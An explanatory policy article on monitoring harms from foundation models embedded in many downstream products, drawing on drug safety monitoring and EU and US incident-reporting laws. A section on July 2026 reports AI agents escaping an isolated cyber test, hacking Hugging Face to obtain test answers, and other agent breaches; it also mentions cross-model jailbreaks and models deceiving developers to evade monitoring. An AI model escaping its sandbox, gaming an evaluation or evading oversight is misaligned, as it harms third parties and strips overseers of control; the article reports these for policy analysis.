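# Detecting harms from a foundation model after release into many downstream products

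## One model in many products, and how medicines are watched after sale

A foundation model is a general AI model that other companies build products on. The company that trains it, the model provider, either sells access through an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests) or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. A vendor then builds the model into a product for users, such as a tutoring app, a legal research tool or a customer service chatbot. This is called a downstream product, and the foundation model is its upstream model. Silent embedding is when the vendor does not tell users which model the product uses.

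One model can be used in hundreds of products, and any fault it has can appear in all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model causes harm once in a million conversations, and 200 vendors each run 50,000 conversations a month on it. Together they will have about ten harmful cases a month, but any one vendor can expect a case only every twenty months or so, and would reasonably dismiss it as an oddity. The pattern can go unnoticed even if every vendor is careful, because no one sees the complaints from all of them together.

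Drug regulators also face this problem. A side effect that affects one patient in ten thousand looks like bad luck to each doctor who sees it, and is recognized only when someone collects the cases. Regulators and drug companies collect them through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Several groups of researchers have proposed using its methods for AI.

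### From model provider to user

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the chain from developer to user into four roles. A developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, an application provider builds a product around it, and a user works with the product. One company can hold several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In other cases, different companies hold them. Microsoft's Azure cloud hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, and the language-learning app Duolingo Max ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

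Chains can be longer than that. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry automatically from more than 13,000 public documents, starting from 36 model providers and reaching about 9,700 organisations. One path runs from OpenAI through a Microsoft Azure licence to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Another runs through IBM, which rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger model. The client's customers are then three steps from OpenAI.

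The map also gives some idea of how much companies depend on a few suppliers. Among the 1,204 companies with model-related links, the best-connected tenth hold about 85% of the links. This count covers only publicly reported relationships, so it leaves out private deals and leans towards the large providers where the search began. It does not measure products or users, but Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the different parties in AI supply chains, points out that an application built around one model's quirks is expensive to move to another, which gives a vendor a reason to stay with its supplier even after trouble.

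A vendor rarely passes the model's answers to the user unaltered. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) sort what vendors add by function. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction the model receives before the user's input, changes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights. Retrieval adds documents from a database to the user's question, and tools let the model search the web or call other software. Stored preferences and past conversations tailor answers to the individual user. Filters block some inputs and outputs, and formatting rules determine how answers appear.

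Providers and downstream firms share some of this work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a process in which the provider supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies specialist data and expertise. It gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data.

Neumann and Singh use a hypothetical case to show how the layers combine. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service classifies all this as a crisis, the company's server attaches a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The company ends up with a formal report on file about a moment of stress. Each component did roughly what its maker intended, and it is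 hard to say which was at fault.

### Who can see what

Each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages. A model provider that hosts its own model receives requests from every vendor it supplies, so it has the widest view across products. But those requests are text, and the provider seldom learns whether somebody acted on an answer and came to harm. Vendors and users also tend to expect privacy from a host, although Stein and colleagues note that hosts may process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

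A cloud company between the model provider and its customers can remove even this view. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock does not share customers' inputs and outputs with those providers, and the providers have no access to the accounts where their models run. Later AWS documentation, however, lists a setting that allows Bedrock to keep the data and share it with the provider. Certain models require this setting. Under another setting, AWS neither stores nor shares anything. How much a provider can see therefore depends on the model and on a setting in the customer's account.

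The cloud hosts run some checks themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's terms or the model provider's, and Microsoft analyses prompts and answers for harmful content and signs of misuse. These checks are suited to catching customers who break the rules, but they would probably miss a polite, fluent and wrong answer about a medicine.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the provider may see nothing of how the model is used. A vendor can run it on rented servers, where a cloud company still handles the traffic, or on its own hardware, where nobody outside the vendor does.

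The vendor receives complaints only about its own product and has no easy way to learn that forty other vendors received the same one. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI in health, and warns that data silos between organisations may limit the alternatives. The user knows what happened afterwards, which the provider does not, but sees only the product's brand name, not the model's. Some of the people affected are not users at all. For example, a job applicant may not know that a recruiter used AI to screen their CV.

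### Why regulators watch medicines after approval

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Regulation and Prequalification*, defines pharmacovigilance as the work of finding, assessing, understanding and preventing side effects and any other problem that a medicine or vaccine may cause. It is needed because clinical trials study a fairly small number of selected people for a short time. Some side effects emerge only when a more varied population, including people with other illnesses, takes the medicine for years.

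Few people receive a new medicine before it is approved. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 medicines with new active substances that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had received the medicine before approval was 1,787 for standard medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median for standard medicines has changed little since 2000 to 2010, when it was 1,708 according to an earlier analysis, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*. Across all new medicines, the median has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017.

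There is less evidence on long-term use. For medicines that patients will take for a long time, an international guideline recommends testing in at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them on the medicine for six months. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 83 of the 154 standard medicines for chronic use met this guideline. The public documents for many of the others did not give the six-month figure, so the true share may be higher.

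Trials can miss rare harms. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of the people who take a medicine, the chance of at least one case among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a harm that affects one person in 10,000, a trial population of 1,787 has about a 16% chance of including at least one case. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 people. One case would still prove little, since most illnesses also occur in people who never took the drug.

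Semaglutide, a recent example, is the active substance in three brands, Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, which treat diabetes or obesity. The European review began in December 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk obesity drug linked to rare cause of sight loss*. By June 2025 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had concluded that semaglutide can cause NAION, a condition of the optic nerve that may lead to loss of vision. NAION may affect up to one in 10,000 people who take semaglutide, according to EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025). Large studies of adults with type 2 diabetes suggested that the drug roughly doubles the risk, adding about one case per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person taking the medicine for one year). This implies that about one case per 10,000 person-years would have happened without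 the drug. Roughly half of the cases among these patients would therefore be coincidence, and no one could tell from a single report whether the drug had caused that case.

This is why regulators separate a report from a conclusion. The usual sequence has four stages:

1. **Report.** A patient, a health professional or a company reports a suspected side effect. A report that nobody solicited is a spontaneous report.
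2. **Signal.** Reports, clinical studies or published papers suggest a new link between a medicine and a harm, or a change in a known one, that deserves investigation.
3. **Assessment.** Experts weigh all the available evidence to decide whether the medicine is a cause.
4. **Action.** The regulator changes the product information, restricts use, asks for another study or decides that nothing more is necessary for now.

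EMA's *Signal management* states that a signal does not mean the medicine caused the event, since an illness or another medicine could be responsible. In practice, EMA splits the middle of the sequence into smaller steps, including validation, in which reviewers check that the evidence behind a possible signal justifies going further. EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and reviewers give reports of these special attention whatever the statistics show.

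For semaglutide, the action was a change to the product information of all three brands and advice to stop treatment if a doctor confirms NAION. Novo Nordisk owns all three brands and could have pooled its own reports. The European system does not depend on a company doing this, because one member state can lead the monitoring of an active substance for all the countries that have authorised products containing it.

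### Matching medicines to AI products

Pooling by active substance is the idea that makes drug monitoring attractive for AI. The parts line up roughly as follows.

| Medicine | AI product | Role in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Active substance (semaglutide) | Foundation model (GPT-4) | The shared part, which can carry one fault into many products |
| Brand (Ozempic, Wegovy) | Downstream product (Duolingo Max) | The name a patient or user knows |
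| Batch | Model version | What exactly a person received |
| Other ingredients | System prompt, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, tools, filters | Differ between products and may be the real cause |

Reports can be pooled at different levels. EMA points out that a drug signal may concern only one strength or route of administration, or a whole class of substances. Similarly, a fault in AI may affect a single model version or several models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite evidence that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) often work on models from other developers too. They recommend adverse event reporting for AI based on existing systems in medicine and transport, with channels for passing a finding about a model to other companies in the chain that may need to act.

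*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to apply drug monitoring to AI. Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. The 2024 paper takes five practices from drug safety and describes what each would require.

- **Evaluation after approval.** Developers would test a system again on data from other hospitals, later periods and different clinical settings, and would study its effect on staff and patients. The findings would go into a periodic update like the one drug companies write.
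- **Case reports.** Anyone in contact with the system, patients included, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction", with the version, the surrounding software and the events that led up to it.
- **Standard data.** Hospitals would describe data and models in the same vocabulary, so that reports of one fault from two places match.
- **Causality.** With a drug, a doctor can stop the treatment and see whether the problem goes away, or restart it and see whether it returns. With AI, investigators would try to reproduce the error and then remove or change one component at a time.
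- **Publication.** Each system would come with a list of known adverse events by seriousness and frequency, with a plainer version for patients and a public database behind both.

Balendran and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They also had clinical systems in mind, where a hospital usually knows what it has bought. Their report form has fields for the AI system's version and developers, but no separate field for an upstream model shared with other products. The term has come into wider use. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treats it as established and extends it to cover complaints, user behaviour and people whom a system wrongly excludes.

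### Where the comparison fails

Every pack of Ozempic has the word semaglutide on it, so a patient can report the substance without knowing how the drug industry works. An AI product need not name its model, so a report will often contain only a brand, and somebody else has to work out the model. Sometimes a brand uses more than one model. In the IBM arrangement, the application uses an OpenAI model only when it needs a larger one.

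A batch of tablets does not change after sale, but an AI product can change under the same name when a provider updates the hosted model or a vendor rewrites the system prompt. Balendran and colleagues count easy updating among the main differences between AI and drugs. A fix to a hosted model can reach many products quickly, though it does not reach copies that vendors have already downloaded. Updates also make harms harder to investigate, because the system that caused a complaint may no longer exist when the complaint arrives. Products that choose tools or other services as they run are harder still to investigate, since two people using the same product on the same afternoon may have dealt with different combinations of them.

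Regulators can also estimate how much of a medicine people take. The semaglutide studies needed such an estimate to give a rate per 10,000 person-years. For AI, the nearest figure is the volume of requests, which hosts hold and regard as commercially sensitive. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for it by sector and region. Even with that figure, it is unclear what should count as a dose. One person may send a single message, another may talk to a chatbot every night for a year, and the job applicant may be affected without sending any messages.

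Most drug harms have a code in MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that regulators and companies use in many languages, so reports of NAION from Lisbon and Helsinki are counted together. There is no comparable dictionary for AI harms such as a false legal citation, a biased ranking of CVs or a chatbot encouraging a delusion. Coding is a problem for health AI too, because hospitals code their data differently and a hospital may change its coding when it changes its software.

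The vendor's additions also matter more than a tablet's other ingredients usually do, because a system prompt is meant to change what the model does, while a tablet's filler is meant to do very little. Neumann and Singh borrow the image of a blended soup. When it tastes off, it may be impossible to tell which ingredient is responsible, and the cause may be the combination. Pooling every report about one model can therefore mix cases that have little in common.

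The reason for monitoring also differs a bit between medicines and models. Drug trials miss rare harms largely because they are small. A model provider can run a million test prompts before release, but those tests do not include the vendor's instructions and documents or the people who will use the product. Running more tests on the model alone would not add these, and many of the products do not exist yet.

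Monitoring AI has one advantage over monitoring medicines. A host that keeps logs can search the exact words that users and the model exchanged without waiting for anyone to complain, whereas a doctor has no complete record of a patient's time on a drug.

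## What a harm report contains, who files it and where it goes

Drug regulators accept a report if it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an event that the medicine may have caused. An age or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient, and the reporter does not have to prove that the medicine caused the event. This low minimum suits doctors and patients who have only a few minutes to report, and the regulator can ask for more details later.

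An AI report could meet this minimum and still be almost useless for finding a fault in a shared model. Suppose a woman reports that a pharmacy's chatbot told her to take a once-daily blood thinner twice a day, and she went to hospital with bleeding. Her report identifies the patient, the reporter, the product and the event, but not the foundation model. By the time anyone reads it, the pharmacy may have switched models or rewritten the system prompt. An AI report needs more fields, and different people have the information to fill them in.

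| Field | Who usually has it | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Product, date and time | User | Nobody can find the conversation |
| Model and version | Vendor or host | Nobody can pool reports from different products |
| Vendor's configuration (system prompt, documents, tools, filters) | Vendor | A bad instruction from the vendor looks like a fault in the model |
| Input and output | User, vendor or host | Nobody can try to reproduce the answer |
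| What happened afterwards | User, family or doctor | A bad answer that hurt someone looks the same as one that did not |

Each entry also needs a note of how sure the reporter is. A model name may come from the vendor's records, an old press release or the chatbot's own answer to a user, which may be wrong. If a database stores all of these as plain "GPT-4", a guess counts as much as a confirmed identification. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies AI incidents by their technical cause, labels each entry "known" or "potential". A harm report could do the same for the model, the version and the configuration.

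Since no one person can complete the form, the user could file the minimum and the vendor and host could add to it. Many APIs return a request identifier with each answer. If the vendor attached it to the user's complaint, the host could look up the exact model version and perhaps the text of the exchange, provided it still had its logs. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators also need organisational records, such as design changes after release and who approved them, and that logging what users write creates privacy problems.

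### Databases of publicised cases

Much of the public information about AI harms comes from databases that collect individual cases, mostly from the press. Three of them are well known:

- **The AI Incident Database (AIID)** takes submissions from the public and runs a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more. It accepts alleged harms and near misses.
- **The AI Incidents Monitor** belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It scans news reports from around the world, and the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has happened.
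- **AIAAIC** (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions. It includes events that could have caused harm, but its definition covers only events that become public.

Most of what people submit is news too. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AIID entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The entry records a decision by the police and would belong in the database even if the software had worked perfectly. Entries can concern any AI system anywhere, so people can do little with them in bulk except count news events by type and severity.

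A database of newsworthy events is quite different from the individual reports a drug regulator receives. If the blood thinner error happens in ten different health apps, a newspaper might cover it once. An eleventh case would not be news, so the database would gain no entry even as injuries continued to rise. A regulator would receive that case as another report, which would strengthen the signal. The databases also miss a great many cases, but even a complete record of newsworthy events would undercount repeated errors.

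They are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, including kinds that no one had thought to test for. But entries are hard to compare. AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none of them covers the whole database.

### Adding up individual reports

Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen propose aggregated individual reporting, which is closer to the drug model. They begin with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It had no formal system for collecting such reports, but it noticed the problem because so many people posted about the same behaviour.

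Dai and colleagues point out that this depended on the type of fault. The flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Many serious faults affect a small group of people and would never spread on social media. It also helped that the complaints were about ChatGPT, a product of the company that trained the model. If the same behaviour had appeared only in 200 vendors' apps, users would have complained about 200 brands.

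Their mechanism has three parts:

1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by a particular system describe specific experiences with it. They need not be users, so a loan applicant or a user's relative can report.
2. **Aggregation.** An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
3. **Action.** The administrator takes a step, such as an investigation, when the combined reports match some pattern.

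This kind of reporting differs from a suggestion box because it requires action. It also differs from a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find flaws and usually deals with each flaw separately, because it aggregates reports. The administrator can be the company that operates the AI system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government or a charity.

Dai and colleagues describe four examples of reporting systems. The US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, is the only one of the four that already operates as a public system. Its administrators look for events that people report more often than the background rate, as happened with myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. In an example from their earlier research, a hospital collects staff reports about an AI tool that writes up appointments. The reports include the tool's text and the clinician's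 edits, so the hospital could find, for example, that the tool makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. It could then report the problem to the tool's maker and warn its own clinicians. The other examples are a charity that looks for discrimination in a bank's loan decisions and OpenAI collecting reports about ChatGPT.

The choice of administrator matters a lot when a foundation model is inside many products. The hospital would see only its own reports. OpenAI would see reports about ChatGPT, but not the ones that users of other companies' products send to those companies. An outsider could collect reports about all the products, but would need to know which ones share a model. Dai and colleagues allow for a shared system, such as a loan algorithm that several banks use, but an applicant would probably know only the bank's name.

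As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Some evidence suggests that scattered accounts from users contain early warnings. In an earlier analysis of a ChatGPT forum, Dai and others found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that someone watching the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. Without data on how much people were using ChatGPT, they could not say how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

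Human reports are still necessary when there is automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents, even though operators were already monitoring those systems. The share may well be higher for harms that happen after the user closes the app, since the operator has nothing to monitor.

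### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for model providers and for companies that sell high-risk AI systems.

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful models. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on such models. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

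The article requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. A voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with updates every four weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. The limit is five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

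A vendor has no duty under Article 55, but its complaints can reach the AI Office through the model provider, because providers that sign the code agree to give downstream developers and users a way to report to them. This is the shortest route in current law from a vendor's complaint to a pooled count of reports, since one provider could receive reports from hundreds of vendors. But reporting is voluntary, and a vendor may not want to tell a supplier, or anyone else, that its product hurt a customer.

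Article 73 is about high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its "provider", so for a downstream product the provider is normally the vendor. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the duty. The vendor reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the vendor has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outside limits, which run from the day the vendor or, where applicable, the organisation using the system learns of the incident:

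- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The vendor may file an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes without first telling the authorities. This rule addresses the problem of an AI product changing before anyone can examine it, but it does not clearly stop a model provider from updating the hosted model that the product runs on, because the duty falls on the vendor.

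The causal test could keep patterns from being noticed. If forty vendors each receive one odd complaint, each may reasonably decide that its product was probably not responsible, and the authority would then receive none of the forty reports that together would have shown otherwise. Drug reporting avoids this by requiring only a suspicion. Article 73 does refer to suspicion in the case of a death, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that an indirect causal link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance. Under the same draft, if a hospital or an employer using the system tells the vendor about an incident and gets no answer within 24 hours, the hospital or employer must file the report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

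Article 73 will not produce many reports for some time. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date from which the rules would apply. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus leaves Article 73's date unchanged but postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set most duties for them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, Article 73 applies to few systems. Products on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing one foundation model with another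 would count as a significant change.

Article 73 does not require the vendor to send its report to the model provider. Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the model provider to have a written agreement, but that agreement covers the information and help the vendor needs from the provider. The parties could add a clause requiring the vendor to tell the provider about incidents, but the Act does not oblige them to.

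The Commission could receive reports from different vendors, because national authorities must notify it immediately of every serious incident. It could group them by foundation model only if the reports named the model, which Article 73 does not require. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so injuries fall under the device rules.

Under the Omnibus, reports about the same model also go to different authorities depending on who sells the product. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now exclusively supervises most systems whose developer also trained the underlying model, and it receives the serious incident reports about them. A report about a high-risk product that OpenAI built on its own model would go to the AI Office, while a report about another vendor's product built on that model would go to a national authority.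 OpenAI would also send an Article 55 report to the AI Office. The Commission could combine all these reports, but its staff would have to do that themselves.

### Legal duties in US states

No federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do impose a duty, but only on frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. Both laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

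- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

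In California the developer has 15 days to send its report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this office will receive company reports and can add transparency requirements by regulation, whereas California relied on existing agencies. A New York developer has 72 hours to report, counted from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, however long it takes to decide.

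A New York report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It does not have to identify the model's version or the product in which the problem appeared. Members of the public can also report, so in principle a vendor could. If an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the developer's report may describe the developer's limitations, according to a memo by the state's governor quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Those limitations presumably include how little the developer can see of the modified copy.

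| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit | Position in December 2026 | Does a vendor's report reach the model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful models | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Applies | Only if the vendor chooses to tell it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems | National authority, or AI Office if the vendor also made the model | 2, 10 or 15 days | Rules defining high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Not required |
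| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Applies | Vendors have no duty to report |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 | Vendors have no duty to report |

### How the thresholds worked in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that agents running on its models were responsible. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. No downstream product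 was involved, but the case shows how high the reporting thresholds are.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition in the Californian and New York laws, which an Illinois law also uses. The categories for access to weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. This leaves deception, which has several conditions:

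- **The model deceived its developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers. But they may simply have tried every means available, and public accounts did not reveal whether they hid what they were doing.
- **It happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
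- **It showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to satisfy, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the laws covered the incident. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials later said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met that threshold by the end of November.

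OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, do include cybersecurity breaches. TNW also points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible.

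OpenAI has reported incidents inconsistently since then. It filed a report in the EU after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although TNW notes that nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). When one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

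Harm from the pharmacy chatbot would be even less likely to be reported under the state laws. A wrong dose involves no stolen weights, no loss of control and no deception of the developer, and a few dozen bleeding patients would not meet the laws' definition of a catastrophe. In the EU, serious harm to one person's health is severe enough, but the chatbot would also have to count as a high-risk system, and many ordinary chatbots will not.

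### Proposals for wider reporting, and the objections

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- more reliable ways to work out which AI agent did something;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly;
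- plans to fix failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons with others.

Most of this would help investigators understand a serious failure at a frontier developer. Preserving data would help with downstream products too, since a complaint may arrive weeks after the conversation. But GovAI's proposals are mainly about developers, and a vendor whose tutoring app gives harmful advice would still have nowhere to send a report.

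In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe what happens to downloaded copies. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No model provider would see such a worm in its logs. Matias and Zhang also want standards for incident reports and their analysis, because reports in different formats are unreliable as evidence. They believe that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend strong rules on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

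There are reasonable objections to a wide duty to report. A small vendor may have nobody who can write a legal notice within two days, and a larger one may have to take engineers away from fixing the fault. The definitions are also hard to apply. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised the terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined, which makes it difficult to build a compliance process around them.

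Reports of harm can also be hard to find among other complaints. In the earlier illustration, the 200 vendors together handle ten million conversations a month, about ten of which cause harm. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a complaint and vendors must forward every complaint, the authority will receive 1,000 a month. Even if all ten harmful conversations lead to complaints, those complaints will make up only 1% of the total.

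Companies also worry about liability. Under the EU Act, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins, and companies may also face civil claims from affected users. A report gives claimants a dated record that the company knew about a problem. The Commission says that filing an Article 55 report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may not reassure companies much, because claimants could still use the facts in the report. Voluntary reporting has a similar drawback because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

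Arnold and Llerena favour a broad duty to report incidents and suggest ways to make it less burdensome. Companies could send a simple notice at first and a full account once they have dealt with the incident. They could report less urgent events periodically, and laws could let them anonymise and combine reports. The law can require short reports for many kinds of incident and detailed disclosure for fewer.

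This approach would suit downstream products fairly well. A vendor could send a brief, structured record of each suspected injury, and only a pattern or a very serious case would lead to an investigation. It would also reduce noise, because software can sort structured records by model and type of harm before a person reads them. Combining reports before filing needs more care, because an authority that receives only a monthly total cannot see whether the cases involve the same model version.

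Whether to include near misses is harder to decide. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. But a language model gives many wrong answers that people notice and ignore. Counting them all would overwhelm the reporting system, so a rule for downstream products would probably have to cover only errors that could have caused serious harm.

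### One fault in many deployments

All of these schemes need a rule for what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments.

Suppose the model behind the pharmacy chatbot misreads certain dosing instructions. Forty health products use the model, and the error injures 60 people. Twenty-five of them report their injuries, and vendors also file reports on ten of those cases. The correct count might be one fault, 40 products, 60 injuries, 25 known cases or 35 reports. A company fixing the model cares about the fault, while a regulator deciding how urgently to act needs the number of injuries. Reports are the easiest to count, but their number is probably the least informative because ten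 of the 35 are duplicates.

Whether the cases count as one incident or several can also decide whether a legal duty applies. More than 50 people have been injured, which matches one of the figures in the Californian and New York definition of catastrophic risk. But if each product's cases count as a separate incident, the average is one and a half injuries per incident, and no incident comes close to that figure. Even if the law allowed the injuries to be added together, somebody would first have to notice that the 40 products share a model. The definition also has other conditions, so the total alone would not meet it. In the EU, a widespread infringement shortens the time limit for reporting to two days, but each vendor knows only how far the problem has spread among its own customers.

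A reporting system could keep separate records for reports, cases and faults. A report is what one person or company submits. A case is one harmful event, which may have several reports. A fault is a suspected common cause of cases in different products. The request identifier would help match duplicate reports, because a user and a vendor reporting the same exchange would give the same identifier.

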